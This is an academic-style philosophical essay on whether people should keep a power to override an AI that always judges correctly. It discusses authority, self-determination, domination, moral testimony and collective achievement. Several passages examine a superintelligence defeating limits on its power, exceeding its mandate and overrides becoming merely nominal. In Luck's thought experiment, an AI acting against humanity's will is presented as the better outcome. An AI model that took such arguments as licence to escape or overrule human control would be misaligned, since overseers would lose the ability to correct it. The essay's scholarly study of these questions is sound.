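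Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. Hershovitz's second patient, Dave, is a doctor, so he needn't obey his mother when she prescribes folk remedies. He might have to obey Eboo even about an illness he understands slightly better than Eboo does, if worry about his own health would bias him. But a correct AI would pass the second step for everyone, on every subject.

Raz's theory is about when people have a duty to obey, and Andy can have a duty to take the drug while keeping the right to refuse it. Likewise, the theory implies that people shouldn't use an override against a correct AI, but without a further argument it doesn't show that anyone may take the override away.

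People may also have to recognise an authority before it can bind them. According to Kirby (2017) in *The Service Conception*, Raz wrote in 2006 that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects. Raz also thought that people who follow an authority keep their "ultimate self-reliance", since their own judgement led them to accept it. Kirby argues that they keep it only if they actually believe the authority is legitimate, a requirement that conflicts with Raz's view that governments may promote true ideals of the good life. If belief is required, even a correct AI has no authority over people who sincerely doubt its legitimacy, but if it isn't, they can come under the AI's authority without relying on their own judgement at all.

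Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's authority makes up for the subject's unreliability, so it is justified only if the subject's policy of obeying isn't unreliable in much the same way. If Andy can't tell good drugs from bad ones, he may not be able to tell doctors from quacks either. This is a strong objection to people who claim moral expertise, but it fails when everyone knows that the AI is correct.

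That leaves the independence condition. According to Kirby, its chief purpose is to make room for autonomy, because Raz sees autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world", whose choices partly define what is valuable for them. For example, a woman who let an infallible matchmaker choose her husband would get an excellent one, but many people would think it mattered more that she choose him herself.

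Some basic moral questions have more than one good answer. A life devoted to family, to scholarship or to God can be a good one, and a person who commits herself to one of them gains reasons she didn't have before. A people can likewise choose between keeping its traditions and trying new ways of living. But if several answers are equally good, an AI that judges correctly will say so, and it will have no moral mistake to correct. People would need protection only from an AI that made the choice for them anyway.

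The condition is harder to meet when a question has a right answer. A legislature of slave owners couldn't plausibly claim that making up its own mind about slavery mattered more than getting it right. The same goes for most questions about what people owe to others. The condition is more plausibly met when a question has a right answer but mainly affects the people deciding, such as whether a small community should give up its language for the sake of better jobs. Even then, the value of deciding for oneself has to be weighed against the value of getting the answer right, and it can be outweighed if a mistake would be bad enough. If the AI does the weighing, the community has the final say only while the AI agrees that it should, so the community is in the same position as Groll's patient Carl.

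Hershovitz and Rondel (*Raz on Authority and Democracy*, 2012) both argue that Raz's theory can't account for democratic authority. The theory may leave out a people's claim to run its own affairs.

### Peoples who would rather govern themselves badly

Anticolonial movements made that claim without first proving they would govern well. In Resolution 1514 (1960), the United Nations General Assembly declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Manuel Quezon, who campaigned for Philippine independence from the United States and became president in 1935, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans.

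Neither statement settles whether self-government has intrinsic value. The word "pretext" suggests that the Assembly distrusted the colonial powers' motives, and an AI that judged correctly wouldn't need a pretext. Quezon, as people usually quote him, added that Filipinos could always change a Filipino government, however bad it was. If he meant that they could get rid of bad rulers, his reason doesn't apply to a ruler that never errs. But he may also have meant that a government isn't really theirs unless they can change it, which would be true even of a perfect ruler.

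In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz defend the right of certain groups to decide whether to govern themselves. These groups share a culture, and belonging to them is important to people's sense of who they are. A group can claim the right without showing that it would govern better than anyone else. Yet Margalit and Raz rest the right on instrumental grounds. People's dignity and well-being depend on how their group fares, and the group is usually the best judge of what it needs. A correct AI would be a better judge. It might still be unable to give people the self-respect that comes from belonging to a group that runs itself, but it would already have taken that result into account.

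Mill disagreed about colonies, because he thought a despot could rightly rule peoples who weren't ready for liberty. But he denied that a good despot would be the best ruler for everyone else. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" managing all the affairs of a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings they would become. His objection seems to apply to AI rule as well. It is instrumental too, because it concerns the effects of such rule on people's minds.

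One way to look for an intrinsic reason is to imagine a colonial governor who is as good as real ones claimed to be. He takes nothing for himself or his country, favours nobody and makes no mistakes. Many people would still think the colony should have its independence if it asked. This is some evidence that self-government matters apart from its results. But people may find it hard to imagine such a governor without distrusting him, and they may also be reacting to the insult of one nation ranking itself above another.

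Rule by an AI needn't involve that insult. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman considers an "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgements about justice and the common good. He argues that the usual defences of democracy may fail against it. If democracy is valuable for its results, the algocrat might produce better ones. If democracy is valuable because it prevents social hierarchy, the algocrat might not create one, since it isn't a member of society and wouldn't live among people as a privileged class.

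Lechterman finds a more promising defence in self-determination. People might feel alienated from a world created by policies that didn't come from their own agency, however well that world served them. He calls this an interest in non-alienation, but it differs from Enoch's idea of living by one's deep commitments because it depends on who makes the decisions. An AI therefore couldn't satisfy it even by deciding exactly as people would wish.

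Lechterman thinks the weight of this interest is unclear, and that many people might trade it for a large reduction in injustice. He cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans and over 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Respondents' opinions of politicians probably influenced their answers as much as their views on self-government did. A country could also replace some of its politicians with AI and still keep the power to dismiss the replacements.

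### The instrumentalist objection

Instrumentalists about democracy think political power should go wherever it produces the best results. Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that a vote is a small amount of power over other people. He concludes that the right to vote is quite unlike the right to run one's own life, and that nobody is entitled to power over others just because she wants a say.

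In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to jurors. If a jury ignored the evidence or convicted out of malice, enforcing its verdict would be unjust. Brennan thinks citizens similarly have a right that those who hold power over them use it competently and in good faith. His proposals are for human voters, but Rost describes rule by a superintelligence as Brennan's argument "carried to its logical extreme".

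A defender of self-determination can accept Arneson's point about individual votes and reply that somebody has to decide a group's common affairs, and that its members have a better claim to do so than an outsider. Suppose a family is arguing about whether to move to another city, and a neighbour knows which choice would make them happiest. One family member will probably be outvoted, but it would be worse if the neighbour had the final say. Most people would think so even if they were sure the neighbour was right.

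The instrumentalist can reply that people dislike meddling neighbours because meddling usually goes badly. That may explain some of the reaction, but not obviously all of it. Brennan's jury is a harder case for the defender of self-determination, because the defendant isn't on the jury and it is no comfort to him that the jurors made up their own minds. An outvoted minority is somewhere between the family and the defendant. Its members share in the power and might win the next vote, so the group's claim to decide has some weight against them, but less if the decision takes away their freedom or their lives.

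### Whether humanity is one self

Unlike a family or a colonised people, humanity has no common government. So in practice a company, a state or an international body would have to hold the override, and each use of it would bind everyone else.

Suppose an AI with correct judgment is about to enforce limits on carbon emissions that would save several island states from flooding, and governments representing most of the world's population vote to stop it. Other people have then decided the islanders' future for them, and the islanders have no more self-determination because those people are human. Colonised peoples were also demanding freedom from the decisions of other humans, as Quezon was when he opposed American rule of the Philippines. The colonial cases are therefore awkward evidence for an override held by the whole species.

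Giving every state a veto over the AI would make it very hard to get anything done. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently blocked 1% of good proposals, only about 14% would survive. A majority vote would let more of them through, but it wouldn't help the islanders.

It is also unclear what it would mean for humanity to want something. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a collective will is indeterminate. Polls, elections and AI summaries can all give reasonable pictures of it, but there is no fact about it apart from such procedures. They conclude that AI summaries of what people want should guide decisions but not bind anyone. Nations function despite the same problem because most of their citizens accept elections as settling what the nation has decided. Humanity has no such accepted procedure, so some people would have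 to choose one for the rest.

The countries that voted for Resolution 1514 may be a better analogy. They were separate peoples, but each had an interest in a world where peoples govern themselves. Each people could likewise object on its own behalf to an AI having the final say, and could claim an override over its own affairs. This resembles the principle of subsidiarity, which says that decisions should be made at the lowest level that can make them effectively. Rost adds that communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even when a higher authority would do better, and that showing superior ability can't invalidate this preference.

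Rost doubts that such limits would last. Legislatures that saw how well the AI performed would hand it one area after another, it would exceed its mandate in emergencies, and the boundaries between areas would be unclear. A formal override would also mean little if people could no longer use it in practice. And some problems, such as pandemics and climate change, can't be divided up among peoples. A people that blocks a correct AI on these problems also decides for its neighbours, and its right to run its own affairs doesn't give it that power.

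## Domination: living under a power one cannot check

People can object to living at someone else's mercy even when they have no special claim to make the decision themselves. The islanders facing floods have no right to set global carbon limits, but they can complain if their survival depends on what somebody else happens to want. They would then be living under domination, which means being subject to a power that they don't control and that can interfere in their choices, even if it never does. This complaint is about what an AI could do to people, so it doesn't depend on the AI ever judging badly.

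### The kind master

Romans didn't count a slave as free even if an indulgent master let him spend his days much as he pleased, because he did so only by permission. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends a modern version of this view, which philosophers call republican after the Roman republic. In one of his examples, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. The employer lets her say what she likes at election time, but she can speak only as long as the employer is willing.

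Pettit's earlier book *Republicanism* (1997) gives three conditions for domination, which Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies to AI. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect at least some choices that are open to the other.

Interference includes removing an option, making it more burdensome, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. "Arbitrary" means unchecked, not unjust, so a master who gave only wise orders would still have arbitrary power. The theory therefore applies even to an AI that judges correctly, because the second condition depends on whether anything besides the AI's own will limits how it uses its power, not on how well it uses it.

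Republicans accept some forms of power. Pettit thinks a democratic state can tax people and imprison some of them without dominating them, if they share control over it equally. An override could give people this kind of control over an AI, but a right to advise it could not, since a slave who may advise his master is still dominated.

Republicans can also explain why an override might be worth having even if nobody ever used it. In the simple calculation, an unused override of a correct AI is worth nothing, but on Pettit's view people gain freedom just by having one. He compares laws against domination to antibodies, which make a person immune by being in the blood.

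Pettit separates two reasons to worry about a powerful agent, the probability that it will interfere and its power to do so. If everyone knows that an AI is correct, nobody needs to fear wrongful interference, but the AI still has the power to interfere. The dispute is about how much that power matters on its own.

### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers had control, people would survive only as long as the computers let them and might, with luck, become their pets. Many researchers concluded that they had to make AI friendly. Sparrow thinks friendliness would not solve the main problem, because people would still be free only as long as the AI allowed it, like a pet whose owner gives it the run of the house.

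A friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would be like a benevolent dictator. Sparrow thinks that living under such a dictator is incompatible with freedom, because people's freedom would vanish as soon as the dictator decided that it should.

Sparrow sees some merit in having an AI ask people what they want and then carry it out, as an executive serves a legislature. But he thinks power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", and he stresses both nouns. Reason requires a government to justify itself in terms its citizens accept. Being hostage means that something stops the government if it fails to convince them, and the ultimate check is their ability to overthrow it. An AI that consulted people would meet the first condition, but researchers who write about superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than humans) generally assume that it could defeat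 any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, people could not stop it from ending the consultations.

Suppose an AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against humanity's interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence, or that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent.

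The same doubt arises about a correct AI. An AI that merely happens to be right every time would still dominate people, as a kind master does, but the charge of domination is harder to make against one that couldn't be wrong. People under such an AI would be rather like people living under an excellent constitution that nobody can amend. They might resent having no say in it, but their complaint would be more about self-government than domination, because they wouldn't be at the mercy of anyone's whims.

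Sparrow's last argument uses Pettit's "eyeball test", under which free people can look each other in the eye with no good reason to fear the other's power to interfere or to defer to it. Sparrow thinks nobody could do this with a superintelligence, and that people would pander to it as cats and dogs do to their owners and struggle to make plans while wondering how it would react. However, these effects mostly come from doubt about the AI. People who knew it was correct would also know it wouldn't punish them for failing to flatter it. They would still be less intelligent than the AI, but that alone wouldn't make them fail the test, since people can look a cleverer person in the eye.

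Sparrow concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider doing it. He assumes that a superintelligence could defeat an override, so he doesn't recommend keeping one. If people had an override that worked, the AI's power would be hostage in the sense he requires, and most of his complaint would be answered. His argument therefore supports building superintelligence only with a working override.

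### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow by setting out his argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
4. So they should not want one to exist.

Luck then replaces the AI in the argument with God. Many people, including some nonbelievers, would like there to be a God. If the argument is sound, they seem to be wishing for a master. Luck conceives of God fairly minimally, as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good agent who could intervene in the world but perhaps never does.

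Luck looks for a difference that would clear God of domination, but finds that none of Sparrow's reasons applies to the AI and not to God. God would interfere only for good reasons, but so would a benevolent dictator. God might consult people before acting, but they couldn't overthrow him if they disliked the result, or look him in the eye as equals. People regard God as an agent even though he can't have immoral desires, so an AI that couldn't want to be unfriendly might be an agent too. Luck adds that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

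Luck questions the first premise with two imaginary futures in which technology makes humanity decadent and fearful, and people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it, and concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something able to interfere for the right reasons still exists. Such an AI wouldn't prevent every wrong. It might stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

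Luck supports this with Anca Gheaus's work on parenting. Gheaus argues that nobody could remove parents' power to interfere arbitrarily with their children without sacrificing more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children. He claims only that if a superintelligence were the right kind of agent to have such power, the loss of freedom wouldn't make its existence bad, and he isn't confident that a real one would be.

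A republican can defend more of the argument than this suggests. Luck doesn't challenge the second premise, and his search for differences supports the third. A republican could also accept the conclusion about God, or reply that nobody has to decide whether to create him. Bales makes a related point about AI in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Once AI systems with moral status existed, it might be just for them to have most of the influence over society, but it wouldn't follow that people should want to create them.

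The first premise holds if it means that freedom is one good among others. Luck's two futures show that other goods can outweigh it, and Sparrow also allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But Luck counts the AI's power as a loss of freedom. If that loss matters in itself, it is an intrinsic reason to keep an override, though perhaps not a decisive one. Gheaus's standard for parents is the least dominating arrangement that still gives children what they need, and a similar standard for AI would favour keeping an override wherever that meant giving up little.

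The two futures also show that somebody should be able to stop humanity from wiping out the aliens, but they don't show that this power should be unchecked. Police can stop a murder and still answer to a court. But in Luck's story all of humanity has gone bad, so a human check on the AI would let the attack go ahead. A republican can't easily dismiss this problem, since humanity has unchecked power over the aliens.

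### Kolodny's criticism

Niko Kolodny doubts that domination is a single complaint. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny, 2025), he calls it an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns. People want protection from invasion, such as attacks on their bodies, and they object to standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Slaves suffer both wrongs, so the example of slavery can't show that domination is a third.

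Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, illustrates the disagreement between republicans and Kolodny with the case of a gentle giant. The giant is strong enough to do anything to a community, but he has no wish to use this power and goes to live on a nearby hill. Republicans generally say that he dominates the community, since he could come back at any time. On Kolodny's view, nobody in the community is the giant's inferior. Kolodny thinks republicans are objecting to the mere possibility of the giant behaving badly.

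Kolodny's view gives people little ground to object to a correct AI, because it would never wrongly invade anyone's body or property. He also holds that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors and inferiors. He has institutions such as states in mind, but an AI isn't a natural individual either. If he is right, people under a correct AI might lack self-government, but they would have no separate complaint about domination.

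Pettit replies that Kolodny confuses two kinds of possibility. A group of strangers could band together and attack you, but no such group exists yet, so nobody has that power over you. A master, by contrast, already has the power to whip his slave. An AI that controlled the police and the electricity supply would likewise have actual power over people. Pettit also counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues a goal across varying circumstances, guided by how it represents them. By that standard, an AI can dominate people even if it can't outrank them.

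This is a good answer to the charge that republicans object to mere possibilities, but it doesn't show that power is bad even when nobody will ever misuse it. Pettit supports that claim with cases such as Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if inferiority were the whole problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be full of goodwill and regret his power. Many readers would think Nora still had a complaint. But Torvald is a man in a society that ranks men above women, and his goodwill might not last. Like the faultless colonial governor, he is hard to imagine without the things that make such power dangerous in real life. The case is some evidence that unchecked power is bad in itself, but doesn't show that such power is very bad.

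Dorothea Gädeke offers republicans a narrower view, which Icardi defends. She argues that domination requires power that rests on the structure of society. An armed mugger who catches someone alone in a park doesn't dominate his victim, on this view, if his power is a matter of luck and ends when somebody else turns up. This might explain why the giant on his hill seems fairly harmless, while an AI would not if every court and ministry had handed their decisions to it. Kolodny answers that Gädeke's theory is really about social hierarchy. If so, it may not cover an AI that has no social rank.

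### Capable AI without disempowered people

An AI can be very capable without dominating anyone. Bales distinguishes power over people from the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to do things, and other people may gain some too because they are healthier. So humans won't necessarily lose power as AI systems become powerful.

Bales describes three losses that humans might suffer. They are dominated if AI has illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they can no longer build good lives, and disenfranchised if they lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. Humans can suffer one of these without the others. For example, they might keep most of the Earth, live well there and run their own society while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would then be disenfranchised because they would have no say in most of what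 happened.

He mostly considers AI systems that don't care whether people flourish, and he thinks such systems would probably dominate humans, at least potentially, if they controlled armies and economies. He is less sure that they would use this power. An AI might control people to exploit their labour or to stop them from threatening it, but a sufficiently advanced AI would have little need of their labour and little to fear from them. This would not reassure republicans, because the AI's power over people would be greater than ever.

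An AI that judged correctly would presumably not incapacitate anyone without good reason, but if it made most of the important decisions and nobody could check it, people would still face domination and disenfranchisement. An override is a better remedy for domination than for disenfranchisement. People who can only stop or reverse the AI's decisions are not at its mercy, but they may have little influence over which plans it makes.

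### Nominal and effective overrides

For Rost, an override prevents domination only if it is effective, meaning that people could actually use it. A nominal override exists only on paper. Legislators have less expertise than the central banks they oversee, but they can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. People may have no such power over a far more capable AI. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming an institution or replacing its officials, but Rost points out that neither helps when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

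Rost considers why a superintelligent AI might submit to an override. Engineers might make the override impossible to bypass, though nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. The AI might lack the ability to bypass it, but that conflicts with the assumption that it is superintelligent. Otherwise it must submit willingly, either because it values accepting correction or because it has worked out that keeping people's trust helps it govern well.

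An AI's willing submission to human override is a problem for republican theorists even if the AI always submits. People could override it only because it let them, like slaves whose master has promised to take their orders. An AI that was always right and held back without being told to would be in much the same position as this master.

That standard may be too strict. Most armies could overthrow the governments they serve, and citizens rely partly on soldiers' unwillingness to do it. Yet few people would conclude that every country with an army lives under military domination, partly because a general needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, each of whom can refuse. A single AI wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. Several AI systems that checked one another would be more like an army, though people would then depend on the systems not to collude. Rost mentions this arrangement but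 doesn't analyse it in detail.

Domination also comes in degrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so even an imperfect override can reduce it. *Preserving Republican Freedom* says that no protection can block interference altogether, but that protections should make non-interference as probable as possible.

An override can also stop being effective without any resistance from the AI. If the AI ran the hospitals, the banks and the food supply, and people had forgotten how to, they couldn't switch it off without doing themselves terrible harm. They would be like a wife who has the right to divorce her husband but no money of her own. To keep the override effective, they would need trained staff, backup systems and sources of information that the AI didn't control. These would be expensive, and with a correct AI they would never prevent a mistake. If Kolodny is right,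 the expense would achieve very little. A republican has to think that freedom from domination is worth the expense even when no abuse would follow.

### Who holds the override

An override held by a few people may replace domination by an AI with domination by them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that people who controlled an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity could take control of everyone else, and that probably nobody can be trusted with so much power. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes the republican complaint that the algorithms of existing technology platforms give company executives influence over elections, and that states struggle to hold the executives accountable for this influence.

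If nobody can overrule the hospital committee that can block an AI's allocation of donor organs, every patient waiting for a transplant is at its mercy. The AI would never have wronged these patients, but committee members can be biased or take bribes. The patients have the same complaint about unchecked power as before, and now also have good reason to fear its misuse. Kolodny's theory also favours the AI here, because the committee's members are natural individuals, and patients can be their inferiors. Replacing a correct AI with an unaccountable committee therefore looks like a mistake on either theory.

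People could share control of the override more widely. To keep a state from dominating its citizens, Pettit relies on elections, rules that apply to everyone, and the right to contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. These arrangements should pass what he calls the "tough-luck test": people who lose should have good reason to blame bad luck rather than officials' hostility or indifference to them. An override could fail this test even if its holders had to win elections, because the islanders outvoted on carbon limits have little reason to think they lost their homes through bad luck.

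Kolodny also objects that a people strong enough to check the state might itself dominate individuals. Pettit replies that the people are a team with a few fixed plans, such as voting, and can't just decide to persecute someone. Similarly, drivers control traffic together by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no collective plan for attacking cyclists. An override could have similar limits. For example, a referendum might be able to halt an AI's programme but not to order the AI to hurt anyone.

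Kolodny thinks the people could still do harm by lifting their check on the state and letting it persecute people. Pettit answers that having a plan for checking the state doesn't give the people a plan for ceasing to check it. That may be true of elections, but is less convincing for an override. If an AI is protecting a minority, a vote to halt the AI is the plan a hostile majority needs. A country could exempt such protections from the override, but then nobody could check the AI's power over those protections. Or it could leave the minority's protection to human courts, which people can hold to account but which would sometimes fail the minority when the AI would not.

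## Moral understanding and moral achievement

A society that took all its laws from a correct AI would have good laws, but its members might not understand why the laws were good and would deserve little credit for them. Some philosophers think that working out what is right, and then doing it, has value beyond getting the right result. Moral realists can agree, because people can want to discover moral truths for themselves without believing that they create those truths, just as an astronomer can want to calculate a comet's orbit herself.

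### Taking someone's word that eating meat is wrong

Philosophers have mostly studied this idea through small, private cases. In one by Alison Hills, a woman who has always enjoyed meat realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend whom she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Suppose she then becomes a vegetarian.

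Many people find it odd for a woman to conclude that eating fish is wrong only because a friend told her so, although they wouldn't mind if she had asked the friend whether fish can suffer. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony", and asks what could be wrong with trusting it if it gives the woman knowledge. Doubts about the friend's reliability don't fully explain the reaction, because people think it is important to consider the matter themselves even though they have similar grounds for doubting their own judgement.

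Sarah McGrath thinks the oddity of moral deference is a puzzle for moral realists in particular. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people are presumably better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. So a realist who wants people to think for themselves has to explain what the vegetarian is missing.

Hills's answer is moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. If the woman understood why eating meat is wrong, she could follow an explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She could also draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. As things are, she may know that eating meat is wrong but have no idea what to think about oysters or leather shoes. Her friend could tell her the answers one at a time, but the abilities come with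 practice, and testimony usually can't pass them on.

Someone who could always consult a correct AI would have less need of these abilities. But Hills also thinks understanding matters for morally worthy action, which means doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change out of self-interest. Hills adds one who does it only because somebody told her it was right. Her motives may be good, but she isn't responding to the reasons that make giving correct change right, so on Hills's view her action lacks moral worth. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* attributes a similar view to McGrath.

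Howell, whose view Hills also discusses, is more concerned about the vegetarian's character. She might give up meat without feeling anything for animals, or her new belief might be unconnected to her other beliefs. For Howell, virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together. Hills replies that this fit could develop later, and that trusting a reliable friend may be a good first step.

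### The defence of deference

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that people rely on moral testimony all the time and are often right to. In one example, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's richer parents to pay more towards the wedding. They ask a friend because their own interests might bias them, and if they kept deliberating after hearing the answer, they might talk themselves out of it. Some people are also better at noticing unfairness, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

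Sliwa thinks the troubling cases have other explanations. If a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, it is alarming that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, he is right to phone. The vegetarian's problem is that thoughtful people disagree about meat, so a friend who is generally reliable may not be reliable on this question, and a different friend might have told her the opposite. She wouldn't have that problem if she asked an AI that everyone knew was correct, so on Sliwa's account there seems to be nothing wrong with taking the AI's word.

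Enoch values sovereignty but also defends deference. In *Moral Deference*, he argues that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that deferring to a moral expert is therefore sometimes admirable or even obligatory. If an AI is better at sentencing, a judge who insists on using her own judgement gives more people the wrong sentence. She may understand sentencing better as a result, but that doesn't help the people she sentences wrongly.

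The two sides are closer than they look. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgement should sometimes ask someone else what to do, and then do it. She thinks trusting testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, points out that even if understanding is better than mere knowledge, it doesn't follow that people would understand more by disregarding reliable testimony. A mathematics student who looks up the answer can still work out the proof, and is less likely to go wrong.

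Another of Sliwa's cases is more relevant to government by AI. Maria has no confidence in herself and lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa finds this very troubling, but doesn't count it as testimony. People who take advice form a belief and then decide for themselves, whereas Maria seems to have "given up as an agent". Letting him choose her meals and clothes would be just as troubling. A people could believe everything a correct AI told it about morality and still make its own decisions, as the engaged couple do. If it also left the decisions to the AI, it would be more like Maria.

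### Nozick's result machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick separated the value of doing something from the value of its result. His better-known experience machine gives people whatever experiences they want while they float in a tank. Because one can object that nothing in the tank is real, Nozick also imagined a result machine, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. If you would have written a good history of Peru, the machine produces that book, and real people read it. Nozick thought the most disturbing thing about such machines was "their living of our lives for us".

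Most people would use the result machine for some purposes and not for others. A man whose daughter is drowning would let it pull her out of the water, even if he could have reached her himself. But he probably wouldn't let it raise her in his place, even if it did so exactly as he would have. When the point of an action is to rescue somebody, it matters very little who does it. Many of the moral decisions that people might hand over to an AI, such as how to distribute vaccines, are more like the rescue.

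There are also moral acts that nobody else can perform for you. If a government has wronged a minority, an apology that an AI issues without the government's agreement isn't the government's apology. The same is true of promising and forgiving. However, a correct AI would presumably leave such acts to the people concerned, even if they couldn't override it.

### A people's record of moral achievement

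Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that whole peoples lose something when they don't rule themselves. He defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to AI epistocracy.
2. AI epistocracy would still fail to give peoples an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.
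3. Every other form of epistocracy has the same flaw.
4. So epistocracy is fundamentally flawed, and peoples have a reason to value democracy however good AI becomes at identifying correct decisions.

The first premise makes AI a useful test case. People who object to rule by professors may only worry that professors are biased or self-interested. If they still object to rule by an AI with neither fault, they must have some other reason. Donahue suggests the loss of collective achievement.

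The second premise is about peoples, not individuals. Under AI rule, individuals could still be brave or generous, or nurse the sick. But they couldn't do together what the British did in 1807, when Parliament abolished the slave trade after twenty years of campaigning that included mass petitions and a sugar boycott. An AI that judged correctly and had the power to rule would already have abolished the trade.

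It isn't obvious who benefits when a people has such a record. Hardly anyone alive in Britain in 1860 had helped to end the slave trade, and even in 1807 most people's contributions were tiny. Donahue could answer that a singer in a large choir also contributes very little, yet can reasonably be proud of the performance. People do feel pride and shame about what their country did before they were born, but it is harder to say whether those feelings are justified. If they aren't, the value of a long national record is doubtful.

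A people's moral record can also be terrible. Britain was one of the largest slave-trading nations before it abolished the trade. Donahue claims only that peoples should have the opportunity for moral achievement, so this example doesn't refute him, but the same opportunity allowed Britain to trade in slaves.

A fully correct AI would know how much collective achievement was worth, and it might leave some decisions to people for that reason. An achievement can be real even if it depends on someone else's permission. If a father deliberately loses to his daughter at chess, she hasn't achieved anything. But if he leaves the room while she plays a friend, her victory is her own, even though he could have come back and moved the pieces. An AI could likewise stay out of a decision and let people succeed or fail. Donahue might say that this would no longer be epistocracy, because the AI wouldn't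 be ruling. Even so, people would have the opportunity to achieve something without having an override, since they couldn't stop the AI if it came back.

### Understanding and achievement without the last word

People need even less power to gain moral understanding. A correct AI could keep the final say and still explain each of its decisions, answer questions for as long as anyone had them, ask citizens to draft their own version of a law before they saw the AI's, and inspire people to act morally. *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, considers how artificial moral advisors could improve people without eroding their moral skills, and argues that such advisors can improve people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally instead of merely telling them how to act.

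Explanations alone might achieve little. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people received advice on a moral dilemma, either with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. It influenced people's judgements about as much without an argument as with one. The experiment measured influence, so it doesn't show that people failed to understand the arguments. But it suggests that people might accept an AI's decisions just as readily without reasons as with them.

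People may also need experience. Sliwa's later article *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills cannot explain why first-personal experience matters to moral understanding. For example, someone who has cared for a dying parent may understand things about euthanasia that no argument would have taught her. If Sliwa is right, people have to take part in moral decisions, not just read about them. But they can take part without having the last word, just as people can learn to drive in a car where the instructor also has a brake pedal.

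Achievement takes more than understanding. A student who follows every step of a famous proof may understand it, but hasn't proved anything new. People have to make decisions that bring about the result. They could do this if the AI let them decide first and intervened only when they were wrong. Harry Frankfurt described a similar arrangement in a 1969 article on moral responsibility. Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, unaware that Black would have made him do it if he had been about to decide otherwise. Black never has to intervene, and Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible for what he does. By the same reasoning, a people that voted to end child labour would deserve the credit, even if an AI would have ended it anyway.

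This is a serious problem for anyone who defends override by appealing to achievement. People who decide first have a great deal of power, but they can't stop or reverse the AI's decisions. They would still get credit for being right, and the AI would prevent the harm from their mistakes.

A defender could reply that some achievements require a real chance to do wrong. If a club's bank blocks every improper payment, the treasurer may well be honest, but the club has never had to trust her. Being fit to hold power is also an achievement. A president shows it when he commands the army but still obeys a court that rules against him. A people that could reverse an AI's decision, saw that the decision was right, and let it stand even though it lost something by doing so would have done something similar, whereas without an override it could only have put up with the decision.

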